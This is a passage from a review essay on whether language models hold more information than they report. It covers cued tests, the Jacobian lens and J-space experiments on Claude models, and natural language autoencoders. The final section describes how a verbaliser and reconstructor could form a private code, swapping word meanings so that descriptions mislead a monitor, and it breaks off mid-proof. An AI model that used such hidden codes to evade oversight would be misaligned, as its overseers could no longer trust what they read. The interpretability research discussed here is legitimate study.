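Setting a position's score to minus infinity gives it a weight of zero, and the other positions share the weight it would have had. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a version of this block that starts at a chosen layer or after a chosen number of answer tokens.

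Researchers have used such blocks on images, mainly to trace how information flows. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model still produced descriptions with an F1 score of 0.4 when its generated words could not attend to the image (a score of 1 means no omissions and no false additions). The information reached those words through the request, which came after the image and could still attend to it. When the researchers blocked the request's words instead, the model failed completely.

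Information can get around blocked attention in the same way within text. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* explains that stopping the final token from attending to a question does not keep the question's content from reaching it, because the tokens in between have already copied that content forward.

This leak could be useful for a partial-report test. The investigator could put neutral text between the items and the question, then block the question and answer from attending to the items. Anything the model could still report must have moved into the neutral text before the question came. No one appears to have run this design with many items and a random cue. A low score would be hard to interpret. Models can normally look back at the items, so training gives them little reason to copy everything forward. A model might also have worked out an answer but left it at the item's own position, which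 a probe there could check.

### A question about one place in a cached image

Frontera Del Valle's experiment with cached images is the closest thing to a partial-report test of a model. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open-weight model, processed an image of four coloured squares on a grey background. Using only the cache and a text question, it then had to say which of six colours had been at a given location. The model had named all six consistently in earlier trials.

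With colour words as options, the model was right 85.0 per cent of the time, and chance was 16.7 per cent. Frontera Del Valle did not convert this into a number of squares, but the formula gives about 3.3 of the four. There was no full report to compare this with, and the model could perhaps have listed all four squares anyway. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.4 per cent, with the image in the prompt. We would expect this if the cache contains everything the model would otherwise use from the image, so the similar accuracy isn't evidence of a separate memory.

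A control called a cue crossover tested whether the answers depended on the location in the question. Frontera Del Valle made pairs of images that were identical except that the colours at two locations were swapped, and measured how the swap shifted the model's scores for those colours. If the model uses the location in the question, the swap should shift the scores in opposite directions for questions about the two locations. It should not change the scores for a question about a third location, where the colour stayed the same. A model that had registered only which colours were in the image could not produce this reversal.

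For colour words, the two opposite shifts differed by 9.27 times the spread of the model's scores. The result for the third place stayed close to zero. So the model had connected each colour with its place by the time it answered, though the control can't show whether it did this before the question.

### When the answer format is the problem

Frontera Del Valle then kept the images and the six colours the same but changed how the options described the colours. Some versions used hue angles, which give a colour's position on a colour wheel in degrees. The table gives the accuracy on cached images and the number of squares the formula would imply.

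| Options | Accuracy (%) | Squares available, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words | 85.0 | 3.3 |
| Numbers standing for listed colour words | 83.5 | 3.2 |
| Hue angles with the colour words attached | 80.1 | 3.0 |
| Hue angles, with a key given once | 63.2 | 2.2 |
| Hue angles alone | 22.3 | 0.3 |

The estimate of what the model had available fell from 3.3 to 0.3, even though the squares stayed the same. The most extreme figure exaggerates the problem, because the prompt with hue angles alone had no key to which angle meant which colour, and a person might fail that test too. The version with a key is fairer, and in it the format lowered the score by about 22 percentage points.

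The model was relying on the attached words when it seemed to be using the angles. When Frontera Del Valle attached the wrong word to each angle, the model chose the option with the right word 75.1 per cent of the time and the one with the right angle 5.1 per cent of the time.

The results on photographs matter more in practice, since tests of spatial ability often use coordinates as answers. Frontera Del Valle asked Qwen3-VL-4B which of nine regions of a photograph contained a named object, using 200 photographs. The model was right 68.5 per cent of the time when the options were English names for positions, such as "top-left", but only 20.0 per cent when they were the pixel coordinates of the same regions. Chance was 11.1 per cent. The prompt gave the image's size and explained the axes. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999, which is similar to the system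 the model's developers say they used in training.

An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had the opposite problem. Its developers had trained it on pixel coordinates, and with the 0-to-999 scale it was right only 5.0 per cent of the time, well below chance. On 53.0 per cent of trials, it chose the option that would have been nearest to the object if the numbers had been pixels. More than half of its wrong answers therefore gave roughly the right place in the wrong units. These errors are good evidence that the model had located the object, despite its low score.

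Frontera Del Valle also argues that coordinates cause little trouble when they appear in the question. When the prompt gave a location and asked which object was there, pixel coordinates lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. This argument is less convincing, because a model could often answer such a question by noticing which of the options was in the picture, without using the coordinates. In the paper's example, the options were a fork, a kite, a bottle, a microwave, a baseball glove and a doughnut.

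The format penalty was smaller in a stronger model. Gemini got 94.5 per cent right with English place names and lost 11.1 points with pixel coordinates, not counting replies that the program couldn't interpret. GPT-4o had no significant loss. Scoring software can also make a model appear to fail. One small model seemed to be guessing colours until Frontera Del Valle noticed that it answered "Green", with a capital letter and a space in front, while the program checked only the score for "green".

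### Details that captions leave out

A report can also omit something because nobody asked for it. For *DMV-Bench*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2026) built an online furniture shop with 1,000 products for AI agents to browse. Each product's photograph included a unique small object that no text on the site mentioned, such as a red baseball cap on a chair. Later, the agent had to find the product with a particular object.

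Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the captions for the agents' memory and was instructed to focus on the product. It named both the extra object and its colour in only 16.5 per cent of captions. But when the memory system also kept the photographs, agents found the right product for 65 to 83 per cent of requests, depending on the model and the number of shopping sessions.

This resembles the difference between free and cued report, but the captions were more useful than the 16.5 per cent figure suggests. Agents with only captions in memory succeeded on 48 to 68 per cent of requests. Some captions may have named the object without its colour, and the agents could open a product's page to see the photograph. The full system stores the photographs outside the model and shows them to it again when the request comes. Its success therefore shows that a model can find the detail when asked, but not that the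 model's states held the detail while it was writing the caption.

### When a specific question still fails

A system can contain information and still fail to report it when cued. A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes these lists along with the text. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the answers of such models with the answers their encoders alone could support.

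In one task, a model was given a photograph with a marked point and had to choose the matching point from four labelled in a second photograph of the same scene. Choosing the point with the most similar features in the image encoder DINOv2 gave the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time. The vision-language model built on DINOv2 was right only 17.0 per cent of the time, below its score of 25.1 per cent with a blank image. The features remained usable inside the language model's layers. Adding trained vectors to the prompt barely helped, so poor wording was probably not the main cause of the errors.

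Comparing features at the marked points gives the readout an advantage, because the researchers tell it where to look, while the model has to find the points itself. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, raised this problem about a similar study and used a probe that read only the position from which the model answers. On a task with exact copies of abstract shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41 per cent of the time, the probe 64 per cent, and a comparison at the marked points 100 per cent. Most of the apparent gap therefore depended on the extra help. After Zhang adjusted the output scores for biases towards particular letters, the probe was still about 21 points ahead of the model.

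The result was different when the model had to match the same part on two different objects of one kind. The probe did no better than the model's answers, although a readout at the marked locations did 16 points better than the probe. The information was in the model's states for the image but apparently never reached the position where the model answered, so a better answer format would not have helped.

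One of Zhang's results suggests that investigators should split questions into smaller steps. When shapes had ordinary names, Qwen3-VL-8B could usually name the marked shape, and it could always find the letter beside a shape that the question named. When one question required both steps, the model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 82 per cent expected if it had combined the steps as well as it did them separately.

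Cues can also come from the model itself. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used a model's own attention to find the relevant part of an image and then masked the rest. This made answers more accurate in four model families without further training.

### Cues for words and facts

Recent cued tests that use text mostly cover what models learned in training, so the prompt contains no list to reread. An earlier exception is *Memory GAPS* (2024), which gave Mistral 7B a list of 48 words and then cues such as rhymes and related words. But each test contained 32 cues, so the model wasn't answering about one item at a time.

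Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the words. They then retested the words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, had answered "isolationism" every time when the right word was "unilateralism". When the prompt added that the word began with "u", the model got it right in all 20 new attempts. Across the English failures, 20 new attempts recovered 11.2 per cent of the words without a hint, 61.6 per cent with the correct first letter and 4.8 per cent with a wrong first letter. In Chinese, giving the first character raised recovery from 4.5 to 34.3 per cent.

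These gains are large, but a first letter gives away part of the answer, whereas Sperling's tone indicated only a row. The formula for guessing therefore doesn't apply. A model might retrieve the word it had failed to produce, or it might search its vocabulary for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. Xia and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by also giving the first letters of wrong words that fitted the definitions equally well. In English, the cue produced the right word on 28.9 percentage points more of the items than it produced the wrong one, but this result depends on only 44 items. They found no clear difference in Chinese, and they leave open which explanation is correct.

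In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer to general-knowledge questions and let them continue. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

To find out how much of this came from the hint, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place. For each question, they gave the model either the first token of the correct answer or the first token of the partner question's answer, matching the two for how likely the model had been to choose them. Either token usually made the model change its answer. But the four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token than from the partner's on 60 to 67 per cent of questions, where chance was 50 per cent. The models evidently had some information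 about the right answer beyond the hint, but the preference is modest, and the hint probably accounts for much of the effect.

Xia and colleagues' cue recovered only 2.0 per cent of answers on 300 facts that were not about word meanings. Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems inconsistent with Sok and colleagues' results. Sok and colleagues counted an error after one failed attempt instead of 21, and a first token can contain several letters or a whole word. Xia and colleagues' facts also included arithmetic, where the first digit gives little help with the rest.

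### How far the comparison with Sperling goes

As in Sperling's test, if the cue is random and contains no part of the answer, a model's accuracy on the cued item is a fair basis for estimating how many items it could report. But the estimate means something different for a model, because its states for the material don't fade as the extra information did in Sperling's subjects. Unless the model is prevented from rereading the material, a high cued score mainly shows that it can use its input.

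The format experiments are further from Sperling's. His subjects wrote down letters and numbers in both conditions, and only the amount they had to report changed. Frontera Del Valle always asked about one square and changed the format, as if Sperling had asked people to write each letter as its position in the alphabet. A model could fail such a test just because the conversion was too hard. An investigator should try several formats, including plain words, before concluding that a model cannot report something.

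A true counterpart to Sperling's experiment would need a full report, a random cue that doesn't reveal the answer, and a way to stop the model from rereading, all on the same material. No one seems to have run such an experiment yet.

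## Changing the internal state and watching the report

A probe shows that an internal state contains some information, and a cued question shows that the model can give an answer. Neither shows that the model got the answer from that information. To find out, an investigator has to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it.

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the number of legs on an animal that spins webs, and a probe finds "spider" in its internal state. The model may be using this to reach "8", or it may get there some other way. If the investigator replaces "spider" with "ant" in the internal state and the answer becomes "6", the model was very probably using it. The answer has to change in the predicted way, because almost any large edit can make a model answer wrongly. An edit can also insert the new answer directly, which gives little evidence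 that the model was using "spider", or create a state that the model would never produce on its own. These experiments need controls, such as edits of the same size in other directions.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran many such experiments on the company's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is a large commercial model, whereas nearly all the probing research used small open-weight ones.

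Gurnee and colleagues took their predictions from global workspace theory, which originated with the psychologist Bernard Baars. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small shared store, the workspace, holds a selection of their results and broadcasts it to all of them. People can talk about what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it, while the rest of the brain's processing runs automatically. This is the workspace in Block's argument for overflow. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with the same function in a language model, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

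Anthropic also published three invited commentaries as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Another is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems. The third is by Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models. He tried to replicate the results.

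### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an internal state disposes a model to say. A small enough change to the state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final states at that position and at every later position $t'$. The shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian relates the two.

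On a single prompt, this matrix mixes the state's general tendency with whatever that prompt does with it. In the sentence about legs, strengthening "spider" also makes "8" more likely. Few other texts ask about legs, so averaging over many texts should keep the link to the word "spider" and lose most of the link to "8". Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

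$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{passages};\; t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{L,t'}$ is the final state at position $t'$. This gives one matrix per layer. To read a state, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and then apply the model's own last steps, a rescaling (norm) and the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

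The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context.

An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding directly to the intermediate state. It works fairly well in late layers but produces mostly noise in earlier ones. Another tool, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to show the eventual answer instead of the intermediate steps. Nanda explains that the Jacobian avoids this because it measures the effect of a tiny nudge. A fitted prediction picks up everything that usually follows when a model processes "basketball", but the nudge is too small to set off those associations.

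Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in a state, so combinations of these vectors can typically produce any state at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that need only a few of them:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space part of a real state is the nearest such sum, and the remainder is the state minus that sum.

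Most of the experiments swap two words. If $V$ contains the J-lens vectors for the two words and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, then $c = V^\dagger h$ gives the amount of each word in the state. The edit exchanges the two amounts:

$$h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c) - c\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ switches the two entries of $c$. A state with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" becomes a state with 1 and 5, and everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same.

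### Which part of a concept reaches the report

In the simplest experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered "Soccer", that word appeared strongly in the lens. When the researchers swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is expected because the lens selects directions for their tendency to make the model say a word. It is harder to tell whether other parts of the model's representation of rugby could have changed the answer too.

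To get a vector for a whole concept, the researchers recorded the model's state just before it answered a request to talk about that concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They approximated this vector with 16 J-lens vectors. This approximation, the J-space part, accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's squared length, and the remainder accounted for about 93 per cent.

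The researchers repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainders. Even the 5 per cent depended on the J-space, because an edit to the remainder can lead later layers to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this by holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, swapping the remainders had no effect. The J-space part also accounted for most of the effect when the model had to name a concept the researchers had inserted into its states.

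The J-space part has 6.5 per cent of the squared length, and therefore only about a quarter of the length, so the researchers had to enlarge it nearly four times as much as the remainder to match the two. The 59 and 5 per cent therefore compare the parts at equal strength, although their strengths are unequal in the model. The result from blocking re-entry does not have this problem.

### Reasoning with a word the model never writes

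The two-hop questions are a better test because the swapped word differs from the answer. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the reply, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the predicted new answer the most likely output on 70 per cent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

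Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had the number. If the animal swap had worked only because the spider vector contained a little of "8" and the ant vector a little of "6", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging the states from different prompts that imply it. They split these vectors as before, this time with 25 J-lens vectors, and tested 90 questions. The table compares these results with those from the naming experiment. A swap succeeded in the naming experiment if the new item was among the five most likely outputs. In the two-hop experiment, the new answer had to be the most likely output.

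| What the researchers swapped | Success in naming (%) | Success in two-hop questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the words | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the concept | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with re-entry into the J-space blocked | 0 | 6 |

The model does use the remainder, since swapping it changed the answer to more than a quarter of the two-hop questions. Blocking re-entry removed most of the effect, so the remainder probably works mainly by helping later layers rebuild the J-space content.

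When Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then the answer, 49, at successively deeper layers. In a rhyming couplet, "fight" appeared in the lens at the start of the line it would end. Swapping it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", including the word before the rhyme.

If the J-space works like a workspace, many different processes should be able to use the same content. The researchers swapped France for China in the J-space on prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked on 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. The failures mostly involved words that were only weakly present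 in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words miss.

### Content that the model uses outside the J-space

To find out what the model can do without the J-space, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped Spanish with French in the J-space at the question's tokens. The model then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text.

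*J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the edit disrupts. That seems right, although the edit didn't change the passage's own states, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words while it wrote. "Spanish" also appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those that the swap didn't affect. So finding a word in the J-space does not show that the model is using it for the task, and lens readings need the same kind of test as probe readings.

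The other main example is the number of characters in a line. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in roughly the right place, which requires some record of their length. Yet no numbers appeared near the top of the lens. When asked how many characters the line had, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked which letter the count begins with, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not move the line break. The results were similar across eleven passages.

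The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the J-space held no count, the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The better evidence is that the model placed the break correctly while the lens showed no numbers.

It is also unclear whether the question brings the existing count into the J-space or makes the model compute a second one. Dehaene and colleagues describe the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible form. The researchers' tests with other properties of text suggest the model does something closer to writing a label. In one test, a question came before a passage about past events. When the model had to predict the next word, it chose one in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it had to say when the events happened, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage.

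A further experiment measured properties and their labels separately. The researchers trained probes for properties such as tense and programming language, and removed the J-space part from each probe. A real past-tense sentence raised the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. An instruction to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python raised "python" in the lens but hardly moved the programming-language probe. The model can evidently represent either a property or its name without the other.

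### Removing the J-space

The researchers also deleted the ten strongest J-lens vectors from the state at each position, across bands of layers of varying width. They kept any vectors for the words the model was most likely to say next, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning but not its ability to speak.

With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell nearly to zero. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammaticality, finding answers in a passage, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher, and fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

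Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. The pattern is real, but the labels don't always fit. The researchers count recalling a single fact as automatic, yet performance on TriviaQA's trivia questions fell sharply after the deletion. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. That would make it true by definition that models can still do automatic tasks after the deletion.

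Reporting doesn't need the whole J-space either. In one experiment, a sentence implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. Sonnet 4.5 had to name the implied country in some trials and a different one in others. With the France vector deleted from the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Deleting the vector from the later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. The earlier J-space layers seem to help the model hold back a word, and the later ones seem to help it say the word.

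The deletion also made models describe their own experience in more detached and mechanical language, though still fluently. Their descriptions of another person's feelings changed in the same way, so this is no evidence that their usual descriptions of themselves are accurate.

### How much the J-space holds

At a typical position, about 25 J-lens vectors are distinguishable from chance, and together they account for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's states. Twenty-five is well above the usual estimate of three or four items in human working memory, but several vectors can belong to one idea. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

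To count ideas more directly, the researchers showed the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at any comma, and one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not reached yet, so it was apparently representing the category. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

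The model could hold two ideas at once with little interference unless one of them had to be calculated. It could copy a sentence while instructed to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, and the two topics appeared together about as often as expected by chance. When it had to evaluate 3² − 2 instead of concentrating on animals, the fruit and the answer almost never appeared at the same token. The answer reached the top of the lens on 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only extra task.

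A model can attend to earlier positions, each with its own J-space contents, so a low J-space capacity doesn't limit its reports the way it would limit a person's. A model with six words of an 80-word list in its J-space at one comma may still be able to repeat the entire list.

### Is it a global workspace?

Dehaene and colleagues call the paper a landmark in consciousness research. Dehaene and Naccache are judging evidence for their own theory, but they also point out where the evidence falls short. In the brain, content enters the workspace suddenly and completely, a process they call ignition, and loops of activity keep it there. A language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers.

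After Dehaene and Naccache saw an early draft, the researchers added a test for ignition. They mixed the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers roughly reflected these proportions, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, where meaningful words also start to appear in the lens, the states lay close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test of memory over a delay, modelled on conditioning experiments with people and animals. Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, proposed a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. In preliminary results, deleting J-space content made it harder for the model to complete the sequence when other words separated the first and last, but not when the two were adjacent.

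Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long divide the workspace claim into three parts. They find strong evidence that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared rules for what enters it and what it affects. The full theory also requires separate modules that the workspace connects, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown any.

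The difference matters because sayable words need not all belong to one system. Words useful for arithmetic and words useful for fiction could reach the output by separate mechanisms, and the lens would still find both. One argument for a single system is that the next layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But Butlin and colleagues point out that a method that selects directions for their effect on later outputs is likely to find influential ones anyway. They think the results are evidence of access consciousness but remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences.

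### What this means for overflow

The experiments give good evidence that the model represents more than it can report, in one sense. It represents and uses the length of a line, but not in the form it draws on for its reports. The same is true of tense and other properties of text. Unlike most earlier probe findings, this one concerns content that affects the model's behavior.

This does not yet show that the model holds content it cannot report, because it answered correctly when the researchers asked about the line length, the tense or the language. These cases are like the uncued rows in Sperling's experiment, which people could report if the tone came in time. To show that content is inaccessible, an investigator would need to find content that affects the model's behaviour but that no ordinary question brings out. Some candidates are among the features that the researchers found with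 a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's states into many learned directions. Excluding features that only prepare the next word, at most about 15 per cent lay in the J-space. The others included one that tracks the loop variable in code that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. But nobody asked the model about them, and a model might well be able to answer a question about a loop variable.

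The 93 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the size of the remainder, not how much the remainder means. Similarly, a logo can account for most of the data in an email without being most of the message. The remainder may contain information that keeps track of grammar, the same concept in another form, or information with no effect on anything. It may also contain things the model can say but the lens cannot detect.

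That last possibility is serious because the lens has vectors only for single tokens. In a scenario about blackmail, it showed only the fragment "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". It found unspoken concepts far less often when their names were longer. To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool from the states that come just before a given word, and it worked about as well for long words as for short ones. They could use it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but they could not do this by swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth". So a concept missing from the lens may still be in a form that the model can report. The count of characters is a stronger case, because the lens did find the numbers when the question required them.

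Another objection is that the researchers built the lens to find content the model can say, then found that this content helps the model say things. This is fair for the Soccer and Rugby swap. The objection is weaker for the two-hop questions, where editing "spider" changes the output from "8" to "6", and weakest for the Spanish passage, where the same edit changes some uses of a fact but not others.

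### Replications

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They computed their lens from 25 passages of 128 tokens, skipping the first four tokens of each. Using so few passages was reasonable because Gurnee and colleagues had found that even ten were enough to outperform the older lenses. The table gives the results as Nanda describes them.

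| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Present, but less clean |
| Answering in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Unspoken associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
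| Two-hop facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. This seems generous for the claim about reasoning, since the two-hop, rhyme and arithmetic experiments are the main evidence for it. Nanda also raises another possible explanation for the two-hop result, which is that the direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". Swapping France with another country would then change the capital directly, without a separate step of reasoning. The intermediate swap worked better than the answer swap in Claude's middle layers, which counts against this explanation, but it did not work better in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the two-hop facts were too easy, and that the rhyme and arithmetic failures came from a weaker model or from mistakes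 in the replication.

The team also made a new finding, that when a text was ambiguous, the lens showed single tokens for certain Chinese phrases, such as one that means "what does it mean". Qwen normally recognised the pun in the remark that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat. After the researchers pushed its states away from these tokens, it could miss the joke and list the health benefits of eggs instead. Across six prompts with 50 replies each, this change made the model less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay. Deleting the tokens had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary.

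Others have begun to test the method on more models. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, which is far smaller than any of the Claude models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models, which should make further tests easier. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size, or whether small models have one.

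## Translating internal states into text

The Jacobian lens turns an internal state into a list of single words, so it can miss anything that takes a sentence to express. Researchers have therefore trained models to describe internal states in ordinary English. Researchers then need to check how much of a state the description captures and whether the description is true.

### Rebuilding a state from its description

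In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that measures the first of these directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English text. Its two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study, and each training step works as follows:

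1. The program takes one internal state from the model under study and inserts it into the verbaliser's prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go.
2. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages about the state, under 500 tokens in total.
3. The reconstructor reads only these passages and produces a list of numbers, its estimate of the original state.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimate closer to the original. It also makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kind of description that led to a close estimate.

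At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received a state from a later layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, asked what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one ended, and trained both parts on its answers as a "warm start". A penalty for drifting from the style of those answers then helped keep the descriptions readable.

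The score is the share of variance explained. If $h$ is the original state, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average state, then

$$\text{share of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average state. Suppose there are only two states, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.7, 0.1), and its squared distance from each is 0.5. If the reconstructor recovers the first state exactly but returns (1, 0) for the second, its squared errors are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. The score is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

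The warm start alone usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models, and from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model. These scores are far higher than the J-space's share of the variance, which is at most a tenth. But the score rose only with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took many more steps than the last.

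A score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the squared error. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the rebuilt state is typically still more than half as far from the original as the average state is. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought* (2026), Hu and Greenblatt found descriptions that mentioned plausible methods and intermediate steps for maths problems the model had answered without writing any working. But they doubt that the reconstructions are precise enough to track small details of such reasoning reliably.

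### What the score measures

Reconstructing an internal state from its verbal summary is the most direct measure available of how much the summary loses. A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose in advance, whereas the reconstructor has to recover the entire state, using only the summary for information about that particular state. If it succeeds, the words must have carried the information in some form. The score is a lower limit on how much of the state words can convey, since a better verbaliser or reconstructor might raise it.

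The reconstruction score depends heavily on the length limit for descriptions. The reconstructor starts out as the early and middle layers of the same model, so if the verbaliser could copy out the whole prompt, the reconstructor could in principle run those layers on it and recover the state almost exactly. The score would then be nearly perfect, but the description would contain nothing except the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ruled out complete copying by taking states from texts longer than the description could be, though some descriptions still quoted whole sentences. The published scores apply to descriptions of under 500 tokens and to a single layer. They also leave out differences in magnitude between states, because the researchers scaled all states to the same magnitude.

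As with the J-space figures, a small difference that decides between YES and NO may account for very little variance, so variance is not a measure of meaning. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and found that, for about the first 100 steps, the descriptions got better at indicating when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem. After that, they got worse at both, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace such information with details that are more useful for rebuilding the state.

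### Private codes

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which words don't have their ordinary meanings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Suppose the verbaliser $V$ starts writing "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and the reverse, while the reconstructor $R$ switches the words back before reading. If $\sigma$ is the switch, then

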